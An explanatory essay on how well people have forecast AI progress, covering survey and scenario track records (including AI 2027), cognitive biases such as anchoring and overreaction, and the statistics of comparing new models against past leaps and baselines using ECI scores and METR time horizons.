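The survey also asked whether OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were would rise in three areas, and all three did. The median respondent had given a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

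### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

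GPT-5.2 reached a five-year forecast within weeks, but it exceeded the experts' 2026 forecast by only about three problems. A reader pointed out that the hard set then contained 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

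These medians are close to the older trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon doubles every 207 days. If the 80% horizon doubles at the same rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours in the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year. With METR's newer doubling time of 131 days, it would grow to about 5.8 hours. Both figures are slightly low because the 1.5-hour model was already out when the survey opened. The panel therefore seems to have expected progress to continue at the slower of the two measured rates.

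Their longer-range forecasts implied slower progress than either trend. The median expert expected a model to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037. Even if the time horizon doubled only every 207 days, a model would reach that level in September 2027. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and the trend may not continue.

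### A scenario that ran fast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions for many quantities. The group later calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Whether time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on which prediction is used. The 80% horizon progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's own forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph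 the group had published, which contained an error.

The grade for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research, was low because the AI Futures Project cut its estimate of starting uplift. It did so after METR released an experiment, following the forecast's publication, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says the grade is arguably too harsh, since uplift did grow during the year.

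The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. A plain average over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, and the group considers those predictions less informative.

In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. The revision doesn't necessarily mean that events were catching up with the scenario, because the group had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The first grading could also have given about 75% under different weights. The largest error was now in public attention to AI, which was much lower than in the scenario.

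*AI 2027* overestimated progress on either figure, but it was a scenario, not a median forecast. AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 in the scenario, while Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a median of 2030 for that milestone. The authors moved their expected dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one author's date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

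*Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fall behind, was about who makes progress rather than how fast.

### Which forecasts miss, and in which direction

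What people are forecasting seems to matter more than who they are. This table sorts the results by quantity.

| Quantity | Forecasts too low | Close | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and contests | MATH and MMLU (2021 and 2022), video recognition, QuALITY, Olympiad gold, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | MATH and MMLU for 2023 (Steinhardt, Metaculus), RE-Bench, FrontierMath | Altered images, SWE-bench Verified (AI Digest, *AI 2027*) |
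| Money | Revenue of three AI companies | OpenAI's revenue (*AI 2027*) | OpenAI's valuation (*AI 2027*) |
| Computing power and papers | | Most computing predictions in *AI 2027* | Metaculus tournament |
| Public attention | | | AI Digest, *AI 2027* |

Public attention to AI grew more slowly than people expected, but the AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue more, in relative terms, than any other quantity. It is therefore too simple to say that AI improves faster than people expect while its effects on the world arrive more slowly.

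Superforecasters did worse than AI experts on all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 the gap had closed or even reversed, at least on time horizons. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found no significant difference in the accuracy of benchmark forecasts between people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 and people who expected it later. Doing well one year also doesn't guarantee doing well the next. Cotra came third in that survey, but her next forecast, for time horizons at the end of 2026, soon looked much too low to her.

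The effect of the forecasting horizon is unclear. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no relation between accuracy and the time until a question resolved. Forecasts two or three years ahead did badly in the 2022 tournament. One-year forecasts also did badly in 2021, but those for 2025 did fairly well. The later forecasters had seen ChatGPT and several years of rising scores, so their better results may have little to do with the horizon.

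Forecasts of events decades away cannot yet be scored. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to judge calibration. They report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in one year. Researchers evidently came to think their previous estimate was too late, but the revision doesn't show that the new one is right.

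### Few independent tests

The people in these studies volunteered or accepted an invitation, and most were especially interested in AI or forecasting. Steinhardt suspected that experts who bother to register a forecast are more often right than their colleagues. A random sample of researchers might well have given lower benchmark forecasts than the AI Digest's respondents, most of whom expected rapid progress. Such a sample might also have been less wrong about public opinion.

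The choice of questions could also bias the record. Researchers build benchmarks to be hard for current models, so most scores start low and have more room to rise than to fall. On SWE-bench Verified, where two groups of forecasters overestimated the score, the best result was already above 70%. A forecast close to the maximum can be far too high but only slightly too low. If organisers had asked about more benchmarks near saturation, they might have recorded more overestimates.

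Errors on related questions also tend to occur together. If the four outcomes in the 2022 tournament were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But a better language model scores higher on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY at once, and progress on MATH makes Olympiad gold more likely. The four misses are therefore closer to one large surprise, that language models improved so quickly, than to four separate ones. Steinhardt's contest also included MATH and MMLU, so the two studies aren't fully independent either.

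The errors in a single forecast can add up instead of cancelling out. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's earlier model of when AI would become transformative. According to the retrospective, she came close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the real rate was 200%. Several smaller errors were in the same direction.

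There have been too few independent surprises to establish that people will keep underestimating benchmark progress. But the record is still evidence against a general tendency to expect too much, because that tendency should have shown up in the benchmark forecasts of people who were unusually optimistic about how fast AI would progress.

Nearly all of these questions asked for a value on a given date, not how much the next release would improve, so they test beliefs about the rate of progress better than beliefs about single steps. The AI Digest survey comes closest to testing beliefs about single steps, because o3 arrived in the middle of it and raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered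 afterwards. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had also forecast too high. He had expected a score clearly above 50%, thought even 75% was reasonable, and concluded that he had read too much into o3's sudden jump.

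## Why does the largest past leap become the yardstick for the next one?

Shortly after GPT-5 came out, a self-described non-technical user of an online forum said he had expected it to feel "as big a jump as GPT-3 to GPT-4". AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* calls that expectation unrealistic, but OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had himself forecast an equal "delta". AI companies had released dozens of models since GPT-4, most of them modest improvements, yet both Altman and his audience compared GPT-5 to the most famous leap.

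Psychologists and economists have described several habits of judgement that could lead people to measure the next leap against the largest past one. People who do this are often disappointed, even if they remember every past step perfectly, because the largest of many past steps is usually larger than the next one.

### Anchoring

Anchoring means letting an estimate stay too close to a number or case that came to mind first. In the classic experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel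 showed 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel showed 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that anchoring happens because people start from the first number and adjust it too little. They support this with an experiment in which high-school students supplied their own starting point. The students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards from there. Anchoring can therefore make estimates too high or too low, depending on the starting point.

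In 1997 the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism. When people consider whether the anchor could be the right answer, they think of reasons why it might be, and those reasons are still on their minds when they make their estimate. On this account, someone who asks whether GPT-5 will be as big a leap as GPT-4 thinks of more chips, more data and better methods, and overlooks obstacles. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the same person starts from the GPT-4 leap and subtracts too little. Either way, the person expects too large a leap.

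Anchoring has held up well in repeated experiments. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated well-known psychology experiments with 36 groups of participants and found strong anchoring on all four questions it tried, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. Participants read the anchors as true statements, for instance that the distance is more than 1,500 miles, so they had some reason to use them. Numbers that people only see in passing have had much less reliable effects.

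Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his co-authors treat the effect of arbitrary numbers as a separate type of anchoring. The distinction matters for AI because the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was real evidence of what a new version could achieve, and a sensible forecaster would give it some weight. To show that people anchored on it, a researcher would have to show that they gave it too much weight. One way would be to remind half the forecasters in a group of GPT-4 and the other half of a minor update, then ask them all about the next model. Without such an experiment, the link between anchoring and AI expectations is a plausible inference from results on other subjects.

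### Striking cases come to mind first

Tversky and Kahneman's work on "availability" offers a reason why people start from GPT-4 in particular, which anchoring doesn't explain. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and famous or dramatic examples come to mind most easily. In one experiment, participants heard a list of well-known men and women and judged whether it contained more men or more women. They wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names. Similarly, a driver who has just passed an overturned car temporarily thinks accidents are more likely.

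In *The least likely of times*, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) tested how such memories affect forecasts. They asked some participants to recall any instance of a type of event, and others to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group then made extreme predictions of how they would feel about a future event of the same type. The British Psychological Society's summary suggests that the second group made more moderate forecasts because they knew their example was extreme. The study concerned people's feelings, not technology, so applying it to AI models is again an inference.

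Still, at least one forecaster's account of GPT-5 fits the pattern well. Peter Wildeford, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the history of language models as a series of shocks: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, and then o1 and o3. He considers most other releases since GPT-4 incremental, and thinks OpenAI should have called o1 GPT-5 because it came closest to a "paradigm shift" like GPT-3 and GPT-4. But he knew these leaps were exceptional and based his forecast on the trend. He expected METR to measure a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. His example suggests that people can remember past leaps vividly without expecting another, provided they have something else to base a forecast on.

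### Overreacting to surprising news

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer have turned a related idea into a formula. In their theory of "diagnostic expectations", people update in the right direction when news arrives, but too far, because they overweight the outcomes that the news has made more likely. In the simplest version,

expectation = justified forecast + θ × (justified forecast − previous justified forecast)

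The justified forecast is what someone who used all the evidence correctly would predict. People expect the same when θ is zero, but exaggerate any change in the justified forecast when θ is positive. Suppose a forecaster reasonably expected AI to gain 10 points a year, and an impressive new model justifies raising this to 14. With θ at 0.5, she will expect 16.

Most of the evidence comes from finance and economics. After a period of rapid earnings growth, people overestimate the future earnings of individual companies and of the whole stock market, and share prices later fall back. Individual professional forecasters also tend to revise their forecasts of inflation, growth and similar quantities too far. But investors react too little to some other news, such as a company's surprisingly good quarterly results, and the average forecast across economic forecasters tends to move too slowly.

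Something like this may have happened after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. In the AI Digest survey, people who answered before the announcement underestimated the FrontierMath score, and those who answered afterwards overestimated it. The theory predicts a shift in this direction, but the two groups were different people, the overshoot was small, and the second group was more accurate. Wildeford recalls a stronger reaction at the time, with some people taking o3 as a sign that AI might advance extremely fast during 2025.

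The theory fits GPT-5 less well. It predicts that people overreact to the latest change in the evidence, so the effect should fade as news gets old. But GPT-4 was still the standard comparison when GPT-5 came out 29 months later. Ease of recall explains this better, since people can easily recall a famous case for years.

### The largest step is a poor guide to the next

The largest past leap would mislead even people with none of these biases, because most steps are much smaller. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, the record rose from 125.8 points with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. If every model that beat all earlier ones counts as a step, including versions released on the same day, the rise took 22 steps, with a mean of 1.6 points and a median of about 1.0. The two largest came from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which beat the previous record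 by 5.9 points in September 2024, and the full o1, which added another 6.2 that December. Together they account for about a third of the total gain, and no other step reached 3 points.

Someone who remembers all of this accurately but uses the largest step as a yardstick will expect the next model to gain about 6 points. If the next step is average, the gain will be more than 4 points below that expectation.

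A simple model shows that such a gap is normal. Suppose that steps are independent of each other and that their sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small steps are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the mean step is m, the largest of n steps will on average be

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The formula is easier to understand with the example of n light bulbs, all switched on at once, whose lifetimes follow this distribution with mean m. The first one fails after m/n on average, because any of the n bulbs could be the one to fail. Bulbs of this kind don't wear out, so the remaining n − 1 are as good as new, and the next failure comes after a further m/(n − 1) on average. This continues until a single bulb is left, which lasts another m on average. Adding up these waits gives the average lifetime of the longest-lasting bulb, which corresponds to the largest step.

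With 22 steps and a mean of 1.6 points, the formula gives a largest step of just under 6 points, and the largest observed step was 6.2. The model also predicts a median of 1.1, close to the actual 1.0. One would therefore expect a record of this length to include a step about as large as o1's, even if nothing unusual had happened.

If n past steps and the next one all come independently from the same distribution, exponential or not, each of the n + 1 steps is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the next step will beat all the earlier ones is therefore 1/(n + 1). After 22 steps, that chance is 1 in 23, or about 4%.

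| Number of past steps | Largest step, as a multiple of the mean | Chance that the next step beats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 22 | 3.7 | 4% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2% |

The gap between expected and observed progress grows as more models are released, because people who rely on the largest past step will expect more and more of each new model, even if the average step stays the same.

### Regression to the mean

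After an extreme result, the next one is usually closer to the average, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate it with children who take two versions of an aptitude test. The ten who do best on the first version will usually do somewhat worse on the second, because some of them did well the first time partly by luck. If steps in AI are fully independent, the effect is as strong as it can be, and the best forecast after a 6-point step is 1.6 points, the same as after a tiny one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next model to set a record after o1, gained 2.2 points.

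People rarely allow for this. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which participants read a description of one practice lesson by a student teacher. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were just as extreme as the ratings, although one lesson is weak evidence of how a career will go. Altman's forecast for GPT-5 is similar, because he took one observed step and predicted another of the same size.

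People also tend to invent causes for regression when they notice it. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent landing and better after criticism for a bad one. The instructors concluded that criticism helps and praise does harm. But a worse landing is likely to follow an unusually good one whatever the instructor says.

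Commentators on AI risk the same mistake when they conclude from a modest release after a spectacular one that progress has stalled. The smaller step alone is weak evidence of this, because one should expect it even if nothing has changed. They need separate evidence of an obstacle, such as the reports of Orion's troubled training.

### Are the steps really independent?

AI companies often release several versions of a model on the same day, and these versions are not independent. For instance, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro count as two steps in the analysis above, though most people would see one release. Epoch AI counts only 17 leading models after GPT-4, and merging same-day releases gives nearly the same number. With 17 steps, the mean rises to 2.1 points and the expected largest step to 7.2. The largest merged step, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview and o1-mini, was 6.6 points. The chance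 of a new record step rises only to about 6%, so the conclusion still holds.

Measurement error is a bigger problem for the small steps. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new benchmarks and models arrive. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. By early July, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented the analysis of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro led the table again, by 161.3 to 161.0. Such changes can add or remove a small step but would hardly erase a 6-point one.

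However, the largest measured step is probably an overestimate, because a step looks especially large when the new model's score happens to be too high or the old one's too low. The 95% interval is 132.4 to 141.8 for o1-preview and 127.3 to 137.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous leader. The true gain could have been well below 5.9 points, which is another reason not to expect the next one to be as large.

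The size of a step also depends on how long people waited for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led for 84 days when o1-preview appeared, and o1 followed 96 days later. Both waits were longer than the median lead of about seven weeks. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, those waits alone would produce steps of 3.2 and 3.7 points, more than half of what o1-preview and o1 each gained. But a long wait doesn't guarantee a large step, since Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only one point after GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

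The most serious objection is that large steps may cluster. The two largest of the 22 steps came within about three months of each other, and both came from the same new method, training a model to reason before it answers. If the steps had occurred in random order, the two largest would have been this close together about 18% of the time. The timing alone is weak evidence of clustering, but the shared method makes a common cause very likely. Someone who relied on the 4% rule after seeing o1-preview in September 2024 would have been wrong not to expect another large step soon.

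A recent leap is a more reasonable yardstick while the method behind it is still new. That was no longer the case when GPT-5 appeared. The leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had come largely from making the model bigger, and OpenAI had already tried that again with Orion and been disappointed. Reasoning models had also been available for almost a year.

The 22 steps leave out some releases, which could bias the calculation in either direction. They include only models that set a record score, and many prominent releases didn't. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about five points below o1, and Claude Opus 4.7 also fell short of the best score at the time. The chance that an ordinary release produces a record step is therefore even lower than 4%. But the table also has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which was probably one of the larger steps of 2026, and it stops in June of that year. By November, OpenAI had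 released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's Fable on the ECI, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

The leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 isn't in the table either, because Epoch AI's public index doesn't score models released before 2023. That leap took 34 months, while the 22 steps in the table were mostly weeks or a few months apart. People who expected GPT-5 to repeat it were using nearly three years of progress as their yardstick, and many of them then compared GPT-5 with models only a few months old.

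## Which earlier model should a new one be compared with?

Some people hoped GPT-5 would be as big a leap as GPT-4 was, then compared it with models that were only a few weeks old. They had changed baselines, often without noticing. Either comparison can be useful, but measuring from one baseline can't test an expectation formed with another.

### Five baselines for one model

The table shows how much GPT-5 gained over five plausible baselines, calculated from Epoch AI's ECI scores. GPT-5 itself scores 150.

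| Baseline | Model | Days before GPT-5 | GPT-5's gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous whole-number version | GPT-4 | 877 | 24.2 |
| The developer's previous best model | o3-pro | 58 | 2.0 |
| Best rival with a score | Grok 4 | 29 | 2.9 |
| The model ChatGPT users were used to | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 260 | 20.8 |
| Trend line | 14 points a year, starting from o3-pro | – | −0.3 |

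Even "the developer's last release" is ambiguous. Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model that anyone can download. GPT-5 scored more than 9 points higher than that model, but hardly anyone would consider the comparison informative.

The right baseline depends on what someone wants to know. A company choosing a supplier should look at the best rival model. A subscriber who wonders whether an upgrade will help should look at the model they use now. Neither comparison is much help in judging whether AI progress is slowing down, because a rival may have released its model last week and a user may have been on an old one for a year. A trend line fitted to past results is better for that question because it accounts for the time that has passed, although someone has to choose which results to include.

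The same ambiguity arose in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. On the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, Astra scored 4 points higher than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol but still ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI had made progress, but by that measure Astra was no improvement for a customer who already used Fable.

### GPT-5 from far away and from close up

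GPT-5's gain in ECI points over GPT-4 was about twelve times its gain over o3-pro. Most of that difference disappears when each gain is divided by the time it took. The next table shows these rates for the ECI and for the time horizons METR published in January 2026, which were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 121 for o3 and 214 for GPT-5. METR's list has no value for o3-pro, so the table uses o3 as the nearest predecessor for time horizons.

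| | From GPT-4 | From the nearest predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| ECI gain | 24.2 points | 2.0 points (o3-pro) |
| ECI points per year | 10 | 12 |
| Gain in time horizon | 61-fold | 1.8-fold (o3) |
| Number of doublings | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Days per doubling | 148 | 137 |

Someone who called GPT-5 a huge advance and someone who called it a minor update could therefore have agreed about the rate of progress.

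If the baseline is a recent model, measurement error can be larger than the step. The 95% interval for o3-pro's ECI score runs from 145.4 to 155.2, and GPT-5's from 147.3 to 156.3. If o3-pro's true score were one point higher, the rate of progress from o3-pro to GPT-5 would fall from 12 points a year to 6. The same error in GPT-4's score would change the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by only 0.4 points a year. But the comparison with GPT-4 averages over more than two years, so it could easily hide a slowdown in the last few months. Measuring the recent pace requires either accepting some noise or waiting for more models.

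The size of the leap to GPT-4 also depends on the baseline. Obsolete gives time horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-4's horizon on the same task suite was 5.4 minutes, which is 36 times GPT-3's but only 9 times GPT-3.5's. Obsolete argues that the smaller jump is the one that astonished ChatGPT users.

GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users had before GPT-5, has a time horizon of only about five minutes on METR's newer suite. GPT-5's is roughly 40 times as long, a far larger increase than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Users benefited from this increase only when ChatGPT's router sent their question to the reasoning model and their task was long enough to need it. Still, an unfair baseline can't fully explain their disappointment.

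### Why the 61-fold gain was once 25-fold

Epoch AI's 25-fold figure for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from METR's original task suite. When METR enlarged the suite, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which together multiplied the ratio between them by about 2.4. The horizons of o3 and GPT-5 both rose, so the ratio between those two grew only from 1.5 to 1.8.

METR also moved its tests to different software, but attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance. The software can't explain the change for GPT-4, because METR ran the new tasks on the old software before OpenAI withdrew the model. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different things. It considers the new suite better overall, though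 it timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

The 61-fold figure would probably be somewhat lower under METR's current method. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until 3 March 2026 METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that shifted the estimates away from the values that best fit the data. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A claim about how far GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4 should therefore name the version of the data as well as the baseline.

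### Frequent releases make smaller steps

If AI improves at a steady 14 ECI points a year and a company releases two models in that year, each adds an average of 7 points. If it releases fourteen, the average is 1 point.

No model overtook GPT-4 on the ECI in 2023. Counting models released on the same day once, the lead changed six times in 2024, seven times in 2025 and three times in the first half of 2026. The average gain per change was 2.8 points in 2024, 1.7 in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* is right that jumps on Epoch AI's chart have become faster but smaller compared with both GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. But new leaders have appeared about equally often since 2024, so these data show no sign that the steps at the top keep shrinking.

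By the same scores, the leap that people expected from GPT-5 came in smaller steps. The 24.2 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were gained by ten models that took the lead in turn, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 itself. Users had already seen nine of those steps when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. If every company had held back its models until then, the same technology would have made the launch look like one of the largest advances in the history of the field.

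Companies also release many models that don't take the lead. Epoch AI's table has six Anthropic models from 2024 and seven from 2025. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, counts 12 from Anthropic, 14 from OpenAI, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. That makes 44 in under eleven months, or about one a week, with 12 of them in the last six weeks. Many are small, cheap models that were never meant to beat the best, so someone who expects progress from every announcement will often see none.

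Business reasons can also determine when a model comes out, and therefore how large its step is. TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a Chinese column about "release inflation", notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It suggests that OpenAI wanted to advertise its low prices at that moment. That motive is a guess, but competition plausibly shortens the wait between models, in which case a smaller step shows only that the company released sooner.

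### What version numbers used to mean

People had some reason to treat whole-number versions of GPT as a special series. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had trained each whole-number version with roughly 100 times as much computing power as the one before. The version number therefore roughly indicated how much computing power had gone into a model, and the scaling laws gave people grounds to expect a large improvement from a 100-fold increase.

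Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about 70 times as many. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 7 × 10²⁵, which is less than a tenth of that, about three times GPT-4's figure and about a sixth of GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5.

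GPT-4.5's name fits the old pattern fairly well, and GPT-5's is the exception. If a whole version means a hundredfold increase in compute, half a version means tenfold, and GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much as GPT-4.

Epoch AI explains why OpenAI used less compute. Until about September 2024, pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, typically took 100 times more compute than post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

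OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and computing power for the necessary experiments, while Anthropic was already ahead in programming. These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

The name GPT-5 therefore no longer meant what people thought it did. Understanding AI argues that OpenAI used it to relaunch ChatGPT as a product and, like Wildeford, that the name would have suited o1 better. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5, the models' capabilities would have been the same, but the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been 16.9 ECI points over 21 months. The model released as GPT-5 would have added another 7.3 points, and people might have accepted it as GPT-5.5.

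The time between whole-number versions also varies. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, but GPT-6 came only 13 months after GPT-5. At 14 points a year, 13 months would add about 15 points, so the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 could have matched the previous one only if progress had sped up a lot.

### The outside view

After choosing a baseline, a forecaster still has to decide how large a gain to expect. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), distinguish two ways of doing this. A forecaster who takes the inside view considers the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people and the likely obstacles. The outside view is based on how a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out.

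Kahneman's own example is a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this when he made his own optimistic estimate, but hadn't thought to use it. The team finished after eight years.

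Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Planners collect similar past projects, work out how far each exceeded its budget, and raise their own estimate until the risk of an overrun is acceptable. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he reports that railway planners who add 40% to their estimate have an even chance of staying within budget, and those who add 57% have an 80% chance.

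Consultants used the method on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, where the promoters expected to spend £320 million including a reserve. They estimated that the project would need a budget of about £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it. The plans later changed, and Edinburgh eventually spent more than £700 million on a tram line, so the outside view had raised the forecast by far too little.

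Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with standard project-management techniques on data from real projects, and found that it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration. But these were mostly ordinary projects with many close precedents, and new AI models have fewer.

The outside view nearly always makes construction forecasts more pessimistic, but it can make AI forecasts more optimistic. Forecasters who expected little progress on MATH in 2022 would have been more accurate if they had considered how quickly scores on other benchmarks had risen.

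### Many reference classes fit

Every case belongs to many classes, and the statistics for those classes can support opposite predictions. The logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine out of ten English people become ill from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis get better there. A doctor couldn't decide from these statistics alone whether to send an English patient with tuberculosis to Madeira.

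People who argue about AI can pick whichever reference class supports what they already believe, which some forecasters call "reference class tennis". An enthusiast might have compared GPT-5 with GPT-3 and GPT-4, while a sceptic might have chosen the disappointing GPT-4.5, and both could claim to be taking the outside view.

The usual reply is that forecasters should use several reference classes and write them down before the result is known. The table shows the gain over o3-pro that each of four classes would have implied for GPT-5. As before, releases on the same day count as one.

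| Reference class | Number of past steps | Average gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| All new leaders after GPT-4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| New leaders from OpenAI | 6 | 3.0 |
| New leaders since o1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| The first reasoning models (o1-mini and o1) | 2 | 6.4 |

The actual gain was 2.0 points. Three of the four classes give between 1.8 and 3.0, so a forecaster who used all four would have seen that the fourth's 6.4 depended on an unusual pair of models. This is an illustration rather than a test, because anyone who picks the classes today knows the actual gain, and Epoch AI calculated the scores afterwards. The classes also overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

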